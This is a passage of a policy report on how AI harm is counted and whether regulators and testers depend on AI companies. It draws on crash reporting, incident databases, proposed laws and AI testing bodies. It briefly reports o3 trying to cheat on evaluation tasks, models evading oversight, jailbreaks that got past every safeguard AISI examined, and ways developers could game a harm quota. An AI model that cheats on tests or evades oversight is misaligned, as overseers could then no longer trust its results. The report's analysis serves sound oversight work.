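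Large companies had a possible motive to exaggerate their coverage. An area with unsubsidised 4G couldn't receive money from the fund, so a map that overstated coverage could keep subsidised rivals out, much as Stigler would expect. The Rural Wireless Association's *RWA Commends FCC for Recognizing Fatal Flaws in Mobility Fund Phase II* complains that the Verizon and T-Mobile maps would have denied funds to areas its members serve. But Carpenter and Moss's test requires more than a motive. The FCC had demanded internal communications from Verizon and U.S. Cellular, and after reviewing what the companies produced, its staff said they still couldn't explain every gap between the maps and the tests.

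The FCC's conduct also counts against strong capture. It subpoenaed two large companies, spent five months testing their networks, published the embarrassing results and abandoned a $4.5 billion programme. An agency that served the large carriers could have accepted their maps and left rural companies to dispute them square by square. In the mapping case, the FCC looks more like a regulator that trusted company models too much and then found little it could punish under its rules. The exposure limits are harder to judge, because the court ruling shows that the agency reasoned badly but not why.

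The investigation might never have happened without the rural carriers, who stood to lose subsidies and had the equipment to challenge the coverage data with their own speed tests. Few groups have a similar motive and means to challenge AI developers' reports of harm. Tradable quotas might create some, because a developer with spare permits would profit if a rival had to admit to more harm and buy them. That developer's evidence would need the same caution as the carriers' speed tests, and the harm-accounting body would need its own staff to check it. The FCC already had field agents, but its staff still suggested asking Congress to fund more drive tests.

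## How reliable are the counts of AI harm that exist today?

The most developed official count of harm from AI covers car crashes. Like the FCC's coverage maps, it depends on what companies tell a regulator, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software firms, to report certain crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

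This Standing General Order applies to automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions. It also applies to "Level 2" systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Millions of privately owned cars have similar systems.

### What a company has to report

The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), don't require anyone to decide whether the software caused the crash, which is one of the hardest questions in harm accounting. A company must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. The report is due within five days of the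 company first hearing of the crash, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A late or false report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

These rules took effect in June 2025 and are looser than the ones they replaced. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) describe the main changes:

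| Crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A truck tows a car away after a Level 2 crash with no injury or airbag | Report within five days | No report |
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital | Report within one day, with an update on the tenth | Report within five days |
| Another vehicle hits an automated car and does less than $1,000 of damage | Monthly report | No report |
| Two companies are responsible for the same car | Both may have to report | One report, unless their information differs |

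Ending duplicate reports saves work and loses very little information, but the tow-away change loses more. If a Level 2 system steers a car into a barrier and nobody needs a hospital, NHTSA no longer gets a report unless an airbag opened, even though the same software fault might kill somebody the next time.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the name of the automation version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still sees all three, so redacting them doesn't change the count, but it does make the count hard for outsiders to check. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three more fatal US crashes from NHTSA's records and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted versions. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that the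 details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

### How Ford missed two fatal crashes

A company has to report only the crashes it has "notice" of. The order defines notice broadly, to include news stories, customer complaints, lawsuits and data from the car, but a company can't report a crash it never learns about.

On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise switched on hit a stationary car on a highway in San Antonio and killed its driver. Eight days later another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers. According to its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on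 an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford then reported both crashes, as the order required.

Ford's cars were already sending it data through one programme that recorded speed and whether BlueCruise was on, but not whether an airbag had opened. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's emergency system called 911 and sent crash data to Ford, but that data didn't include whether BlueCruise was active. Ford had built these systems for other purposes, but they gave it most of what it needed to detect such a crash. Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to ArcaMax, and said it would consider the recommendations seriously.

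Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported from data its cars transmit automatically. More than half of new 2023 models from nine other large carmakers had the equipment for Level 2 driving, so the NTSB concluded that the database of these reports probably misses many crashes. Some of the gap between Tesla and the other carmakers may come from how well the systems work or how often drivers use them.

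A harm quota based on these reports would penalize the companies that look hardest for harm. Suppose two carmakers sell equal numbers of identical cars, and each has 1,000 reportable crashes a year. One gets a signal whenever an airbag opens and learns of 900 crashes. The other waits for drivers to call and learns of 100. If each has permits for 500 crashes, the first is 400 over its limit and the second has 400 permits to spare. If permits are tradable, the second could sell its spare permits to the first. If it installed the same airbag signal, it would have no spare permits and would need 400 more.

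The NTSB wants NHTSA to require that new cars with Level 2 systems notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports instead suggests requiring any company that can receive data from its cars to find and report crashes. The Consumer Reports rule would be easier to adopt, but unlike the NTSB's, it would let a carmaker avoid the duty by building cars that send less data.

Even a complete count wouldn't show which system is safest, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns about this. Trends are hard to interpret too. The NTSB's figures imply roughly 2,900 Level 2 crashes in four and a half years, while NHTSA now expects about 3,700 reports a year. The two agencies may count slightly differently, but an increase that large could come from more cars with the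 technology, better detection, more dangerous software, or all three.

### Did the car industry capture the count?

In late 2024 Reuters reported that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the order. Tesla had the most to gain from abolition, because it files most of the Level 2 reports and looks worse than competitors that may simply know less about their own crashes. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been a leading donor to Trump's campaign. The administration kept the order, in the weaker form that took effect in 2025.

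The rest of the industry has its own complaints. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association of carmakers and technology companies, points out that a company must examine every crash it hears about to find the few it has to report. Carmakers already send NHTSA about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under another rule, and some states want reports of their own. The association would accept a single national database if it replaced state and local reporting. It also asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports and to count a system as "on" only if it was active in the five seconds before a crash, instead of 30.

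Some of this is reasonable, because reporting one crash to several agencies on different forms is wasteful and the missing mileage data do limit what anyone can conclude. But a five-second window would leave out a crash in which the software left a confused driver to handle a dangerous situation ten seconds before impact. Ending Level 2 reports would have removed both fatal Ford crashes from the count.

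NHTSA refused both requests in May 2026. It kept Level 2 reporting because the reports had informed numerous investigations, and it kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover between software and driver. The order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information from companies, and the last approval covered three years from March 2023. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA asked for another three years and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation.

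NHTSA also rejected requests for independent verification of the reports, saying it would delay them and add to companies' work. The agency does compare the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and it can investigate further. This is a partial check, but it wouldn't easily reveal a crash in which neither the police nor the driver mentioned the software.

On Carpenter and Moss's test, the public interest is fairly clear, because NHTSA says it created the order to get timely notice of crashes that might reveal defects. The 2025 changes moved policy somewhat away from that goal, and the industry wanted less reporting. NHTSA also dropped a plan in 2025 to require cars to record data about their automated systems, as European rules already do for new models. But evidence that the industry's efforts caused these decisions is missing. The administration had promised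 to reduce regulation generally and might have made the same changes without hearing from carmakers. Musk's donations and Tesla's interest establish a motive, but NHTSA kept the order, though abolishing it would have helped Tesla most.

NHTSA's refusal to end Level 2 reports is also evidence against strong capture. The notice rule that let Ford miss two fatal crashes has been much the same since 2021, so the 2025 changes can't explain why Ford missed them. The NTSB also didn't find that Ford had designed its data systems to avoid learning about crashes. The best explanation so far is a badly designed reporting duty, along with some political deregulation. Internal emails about why a carmaker chose not to transmit airbag data could change that judgement.

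### Incidents that somebody has to publish

Outside transport, most counts of AI harm come from volunteers and researchers. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor began building in late 2018. He wanted AI companies to learn from one another's failures as airlines do. Anyone can submit a public report of an incident, such as a news story, and editors decide whether to add it.

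A count based on published accounts has one big advantage over the crash reports, because a developer can't keep an incident out by failing to report it. But an incident is counted only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and publishes an account. A chatbot that tells a student to die is more likely to make the news than the 10,000th person to lose $300 to a well-written scam. News coverage could even fall as a type of harm becomes common, so the count might drop while the harm grows.

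*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database with two similar collections and found 9,001 separate incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. About two-thirds came from an automatic news monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The total is about 1% of the cybercrime complaints that the FBI received in 2024 alone. Many of those crimes had nothing to do with AI, and one "incident" can cover many victims, but it is hard to believe that a decade of AI harm worldwide amounts to so few events.

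Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies had disclosed these harms. US-listed companies must tell investors about risks that matter to the value of their shares, and can be liable for false statements. The study matched 1,901 incidents to what the companies involved had disclosed before and after. For half of the incidents, the company had never mentioned that type of risk, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

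Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk to investors for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. For example, when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Google's owner, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. It had not warned them about the type of risk involved when changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60% to 80%. Alphabet can lose customers when its chatbot fails, but the lost traffic mostly hurt the media outlets.

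Language models classified most of the material, though they agreed closely with a human on a sample. The result also depends partly on how finely one sorts the risks. Even if a company got credit for mentioning any AI harm at all, 26% of the incidents would have no matching disclosure. The filings suggest what a developer would leave out of a harm report if nobody could make it pay, although they were not meant to count harm to outsiders.

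### Why a company might prefer not to know

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says companies still don't share their incidents after eight years of invitations because of liability. Someone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and their lawyers would look for an honest internal account of what went wrong, which courts can order the company to hand over. The danger has become more concrete since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases waiting.

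Suppose a family sues a developer for $50 million over a death. The family has a 20% chance of winning without the developer's records of similar cases and a 50% chance with them, so having those records adds $15 million to the developer's expected damages. The records might save the developer more than that by preventing later deaths, but those savings are uncertain, and the lawsuit has already been filed.

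McGregor bases his account on long experience and conversations, not on a measurement of how many records companies have avoided writing. He also says many companies keep "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". A harm-accounting body could ask for those, since companies need them to run their products, but companies might then word them more cautiously.

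His proposed remedies would do more for safety than for an outside count. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer but leave a verifier very little to read. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments already collect data on software vulnerabilities and companies resist that less. A government that collected only security incidents would miss most of the harms in his database, including suicides and discrimination.

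McGregor hopes that AI will adopt aviation's habit of treating a first failure as a chance to learn, without blame. A harm quota makes that harder because reporting harm can cost the developer money. If developers pay $1 million for each unit over the limit, an engineer who reports 20 unrecorded units could cost the company $20 million. A government could keep a confidential, blame-free reporting system for learning and measure use of the quota separately, with evidence that doesn't come from the developer. It would have to promise convincingly never to use the confidential reports for penalties, and accept that it would know about some harm it couldn't charge for.

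### Laws that require a report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to national authorities, though the EU has been moving to postpone its high-risk rules. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) overlooks SB 53 when it calls the EU's scheme the only mandatory one of its kind as of May 2026.

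Neither law could support a quota on its own. Both cover only grave cases, as McGregor points out. If a thousand people each lose $1,000 to fraud, the damage totals $1 million, but no single loss looks like a serious incident. McGregor adds that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to collect and analyse such reports at scale. The EU's high-risk reports go to authorities, not the public. California's deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it has the same weakness as NHTSA's notice rule.

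H.R. 9333, one of two competing bills in Congress, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up voluntary reporting of AI "flaws". Representative Deborah Ross introduced it with two colleagues on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as a condition that lets someone violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it has harmed anybody. The national database would therefore count flaws regardless of how many people each one harmed. For incidents, NIST would only bring people together to consider whether voluntary tracking was useful and worth the cost, and it would have three years to report to Congress. Only NIST, universities and research institutions could run the database, which is a sensible protection.

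Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, would require companies to tell the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering certain dangerous events, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the bill's only sponsor and shows that it went to a House committee on 25 June. The bill is stricter about who must report, but it looks more like a warning system for the most alarming behaviour than a count of everyday harm.

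### Which choices leave the count with the firm

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the literature and nine reporting systems from other dangerous industries. They divide the design of such a system into seven choices. Their aim is to help governments choose, not to predict capture, but each choice can also leave more or less of the count in a firm's hands:

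| Design choice | Leaves the count with the firm | Takes some of it away |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Early warning only | A total, with data on how much people use the system |
| Who reports, and to whom | The developer, to an authority that keeps the reports secret | Victims, police, banks and hospitals too, to a body that publishes |
| Type of incident | Events that the developer believes AI caused | Events with a visible sign, such as an opened airbag |
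| Level of risk | Only grave harm that has already happened | Smaller harms and near misses as well |
| Enforcement | Voluntary reports, or a duty limited to what the firm has heard about | Fines, and a duty to detect incidents |
| Anonymity | Staff can report only through their employer | Staff can report in confidence |
| After the report | The authority files it | Investigators check a sample |

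NHTSA's order covers visible signs of harm well and carries real fines, but it lets companies decide how much they find out. The EU and California require reports of only the most serious events. H.R. 9333 would let whoever finds a flaw decide whether to report it. Voluntary reporting has a discouraging record in the US health system, where CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that it missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

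For general-purpose AI, the choice of who reports probably matters most. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a "detection asymmetry" in which developers see almost all of the early warning signs but have the least reason to report them, while people who could assess the harm never see what triggered it. A bank knows that a customer lost money, and the developer may have the conversation in which a criminal wrote the scam message, but neither can count the case alone. Tests of a model before release don't supply the missing count, because they measure what the model can do, not what people did with it.

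CSET recommends combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. A harm-accounting body could then match a bank's fraud claims against a developer's logs and look for cases that appear in only one of them. This would be slow and raise serious privacy problems, but something similar already happens with road crashes. Police at a crash in Philadelphia couldn't get information about the car's software, so NTSB investigators asked Ford, which then had to report the crash. When a bank never asks how a fraudulent message was written, no similar series of inquiries gets the case counted.

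## How dependent on AI companies are the bodies that test and regulate them?

Several organisations already test AI developers' models, but no official body yet matches a bank's fraud claims against a developer's logs. A future verifier would probably inherit some of the testers' staff, methods and agreements, along with any dependence on AI companies. A tester may depend on a developer for permission, money, information or former employees.

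### A small American tester

The US government body that tests AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then added "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, to the name in 2026.

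The centre tests models and writes guidance, but no developer or government department has to follow its advice. It is also industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. NIST says the centre's duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. An administration can openly choose to combine testing with helping the industry, so the combination isn't evidence of capture. But a unit that defends American AI companies abroad would be an awkward choice to count the harm they do.

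CAISI's budget is only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. IFP, a think tank, estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year.

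CAISI's directors haven't lasted long. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the post for four days in April 2026. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The head of NIST took over as acting director, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. Edwards and Waverman counted fixed terms among the safeguards that protect telecom regulators from ministers, and CAISI's directors clearly had no such protection.

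In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal and reported in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the pause and the departures of both directors.

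The halt wasn't complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July. NIST also lists a joint assessment with the British institute and new guidance, including a draft open for comment until February 2027. But since June, all the model assessments on the list have been of Chinese models. The list shows no assessment of a particular American model since CAISI was renamed in 2025, so the June order may have reinforced an existing practice. Readers who want to know the weaknesses of an American model have to rely mainly on its developer and on testers elsewhere.

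### Political control or capture?

American developers benefit when the government publishes their Chinese rivals' faults and not their own. That meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test, which also requires evidence that the industry caused the shift.

Most of the available evidence points to the White House. Burns lost his job at least partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, one of the largest developers. The administration also restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its results had little influence on the decision. Cabinet members, White House staff and several business leaders competed to persuade the president. Some business leaders may have wanted to weaken the centre or hurt a competitor,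 but nobody has produced emails or meeting notes that show it.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, two former government officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried. Some critics fear that the White House will mute findings to please technology companies, though they don't identify a finding that officials changed for a company. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

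An informal reporting line would make such a change hard to detect. If an official asked the centre to drop a result, the request might leave no public record, and outsiders would see only that no report had appeared. Outsiders could compare published test results with later decisions.

OpenAI's behaviour is also evidence against a simple story of capture. Its *Public policy agenda* calls on Congress to strengthen the centre, and a company that wanted a helpless regulator would have no reason to ask for a better-funded one. But the proposal has some advantages for OpenAI. The centre would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but it would not "approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The federal framework would also override state laws on the same risks, as the Institute for Security and Technology's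 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains. OpenAI would then answer to one federal tester that could not block its models, instead of to several states that might adopt stricter rules.

By September OpenAI was asking for more regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* describes a proposal for compulsory incident reports, independent assessments, and alignment tests before a model's release. These requirements are hard to explain as an attempt to get weak regulation, but they might still favour large developers that can afford the tests. OpenAI also risks little by proposing them publicly if Congress is unlikely to pass them. Its lobbyists' private requests would be better evidence of its intentions.

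The centre's small budget has other explanations too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). When legislators tried to authorise more money in June, a House rule limited them to $20 million. An early draft of another bill would have authorised $100 million. Ordinary budget politics can keep a testing body weak even when a leading developer and a senior White House official both say it needs more resources.

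### Why the British institute finds more

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. Based on the American figures, this implies that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that the American centre found.

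Extra money and staff probably explain much of the difference, though the American centre may have found faults that the developers didn't credit to it. AISI also has closer links to people who make decisions. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. These links help its findings reach people in government, but they could also make it easier for a prime minister to discourage an inconvenient result.

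AISI can't force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. The government that negotiates them also wants other things from the same companies. In 2025 Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that covered safety as well as matters such as AI in public services. A minister who hopes a company will build a data centre might not welcome a damaging test result for its model. That would be a motive for leniency, but it doesn't prove that any leniency has occurred.

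The institute has published bad news about the industry, but often without naming the company concerned. In May 2024 it reported that leading models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but it identified the models only by colours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. Findings like these can help the whole industry improve, but they put little pressure on any one developer and don't provide the number for each firm that a harm quota needs.

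AISI and the American centre were more direct about Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In a passage that Khanna quotes, they reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Rivalry with China is one likely reason for naming the model, and access may be another. A tester can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and run it without asking the developer, who can't retaliate by withholding the current version. The developer of a closed American model could respond to an unfriendly report by denying the tester early access to the next model, unless the tester had a legal right to it.

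Developers also decide what to put in their own technical reports. If a report lists three faults that AISI found, readers can't tell whether AISI found others. AISI could reduce this problem by publishing the number and severity of its findings for each model and withholding only the details that would help an attacker.

### Testers that need a developer's consent

METR, a non-profit research group in California, tests whether AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. It is funded mainly by donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders. It says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models and credits for running them. This avoids the conflict of interest that rating agencies have when they are paid by the issuers they rate. But METR still needs a developer's cooperation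 to test a model before release.

OpenAI has given METR access to its models on varying terms. When METR tested o3 in April 2025, it reported that it had done the work in a relatively short time and that o3 had tried to cheat on some tasks. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI gave METR more information, including access to the model's written reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) and added that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. Readers who see the disclosure know to be careful, but they can't know what METR would have written without the condition.

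OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI published in November 2024. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged the funding that day. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about it.

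Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that this had been a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch explained that OpenAI owned the 300 questions it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them from the company.

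Epoch later tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of questions had changed. The 50 questions with hidden solutions provide a better check, because a model trained on the known answers should do worse on them than on the rest. But on only 50 questions, a model with a true score of 25% would typically score about six percentage points higher or lower by chance, so only a large gap would be convincing.

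OpenAI's payment doesn't seem to have made the problems easier. The concern was that the company being tested had the answers and outsiders didn't know it. A harm-accounting body that took money from a developer could face the same suspicion even if its measurements were perfect. It could address part of that suspicion by publishing its contract with the developer before releasing its first result.

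### Twenty-seven tries at a ranking

LMArena runs a popular public ranking, formerly called Chatbot Arena, in which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers had been able to test several private versions of a model there and publish a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the ranking's data on what users asked and preferred, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%.

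Private testing can raise a score without improving the model. If a developer enters 27 equally good versions and chance typically moves each score by ten points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer could use the same method to meet a harm quota by reporting the lowest of several estimates. If each estimate is typically off by 20 units, the lowest of 27 will be about 40 units too low on average. A developer that causes 135 units of harm could then report 95, just inside a quota of 100, without falsifying any estimate. Bond issuers gained in a similar way when they could discard unfavourable ratings.

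LMArena disputed some of the study's figures and said that private testing was open to any developer, and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more models than others. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the ranking, so they weren't neutral either. LMArena could remove the luck by scoring a model only on votes cast after its release, but the developer would still have what it had learned about voters' tastes from earlier rounds.

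Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the version the public could download. LMArena said in April 2025 that Meta's reading of the rules wasn't what it expected from developers, and it revised the rules. Later that year LMArena began selling evaluations to developers, which made some of the companies it ranks potential customers.

| Tester | Main source of money | What it needs from developers | How bad news can stay hidden |
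|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US government | Voluntary access to closed models | Officials stop publication |
| AISI | UK government | Voluntary access to closed models | Reports leave out the company's name |
| METR | Donors | Early access, information and free credits | The developer has to approve a report |
| Epoch AI, for FrontierMath | OpenAI, for the original questions | Funding, and access to models | The contract delays disclosure of the funder |
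| LMArena | Investors and paying customers | Models to rank | The developer withdraws a private version |

The remedies for a harm-accounting body would be fairly simple to write down. It could register each test before it starts, publish all the results, and give the verifier a legal right of access to the model that the public will use. Developers would have reasonable objections to revealing trade secrets or details that help attackers. The body could withhold both and still publish the score.

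### Do AI companies shape the rules?

Testers can work only with the powers and definitions that legislators and agencies give them, so companies may find it more useful to influence the rules than the testers. Three studies have examined that influence in AI, using interviews, news reports and public comments.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most.

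| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of industry experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the most relevant to a harm quota because it includes choosing what to measure. One AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in AI-generated text and images as the main test of ethics, which draws attention away from harms to workers or democracy. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know the numbers better than anyone in government. Debates over a unit of harm would largely be about such details.

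Information overload, the tactic Wagner thought so important in pollution rules, came up in only one interview. This may be because the United States had few AI rules to comment on in early 2024. Most experts worried about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using the rules to affect competition. One doubted that regulation would add much of a barrier when training a model could already cost a billion dollars.

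These counts show which channels informed people noticed, not which work best, and a dinner with a senator is easier to remember than a figure missing from a technical annex. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list may have prompted some of their answers. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they didn't share one view of the public interest that policy could have shifted away from. Most of them didn't think industry had captured US AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had, although the interviews took place before most of the events at the American testing centre.

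The study cites reports that many AI companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public, which is a reason to be careful with their public support. It also describes a less obvious problem with hiring experts. Companies had helped to fund technical advisers in Congress, and a former staffer thought that more technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to propose extreme rules. That might mean better laws or laws that suit the funders, and the interviews don't show which.

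*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more alarming conclusion. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, revolving doors and exaggerated claims about technology, and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In 49 articles it also finds an argument that could justify industry influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

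Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with regulation and attempts to influence it. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. So the total of 249 depends heavily on which articles the researchers chose. It also doesn't measure how common lobbying is, since a private meeting makes the news only if a reporter hears about it.

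Deciding what counted was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but a different pair of researchers might have settled on different mechanisms.

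Some of the mechanisms are also much broader than capture. "Disregard existing laws" was among the most common, but a company that breaks copyright or privacy law hasn't turned a regulator toward its own interests, though it may do real damage. Complaints about unfair rules count as "playing victim", though some may be justified. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. They still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but a count of news stories can't support that. Their list is more useful to investigators, who could check a particular decision for each of the 27 mechanisms.

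The third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examines what companies submit to regulators. The researchers collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against a sample labelled by people.

Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, advocacy groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, while the trade associations that often represent them made more use of laws and government documents.

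Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control regulators' information. But their method is a weak test of Wagner's version of that idea. She was concerned with how much companies submit, and comparing submissions at equal length removes that advantage. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, where a company could put hundreds of pages. Their "business" category covers every kind of firm that commented, so a frontier developer's submissions could be quite different from the average.

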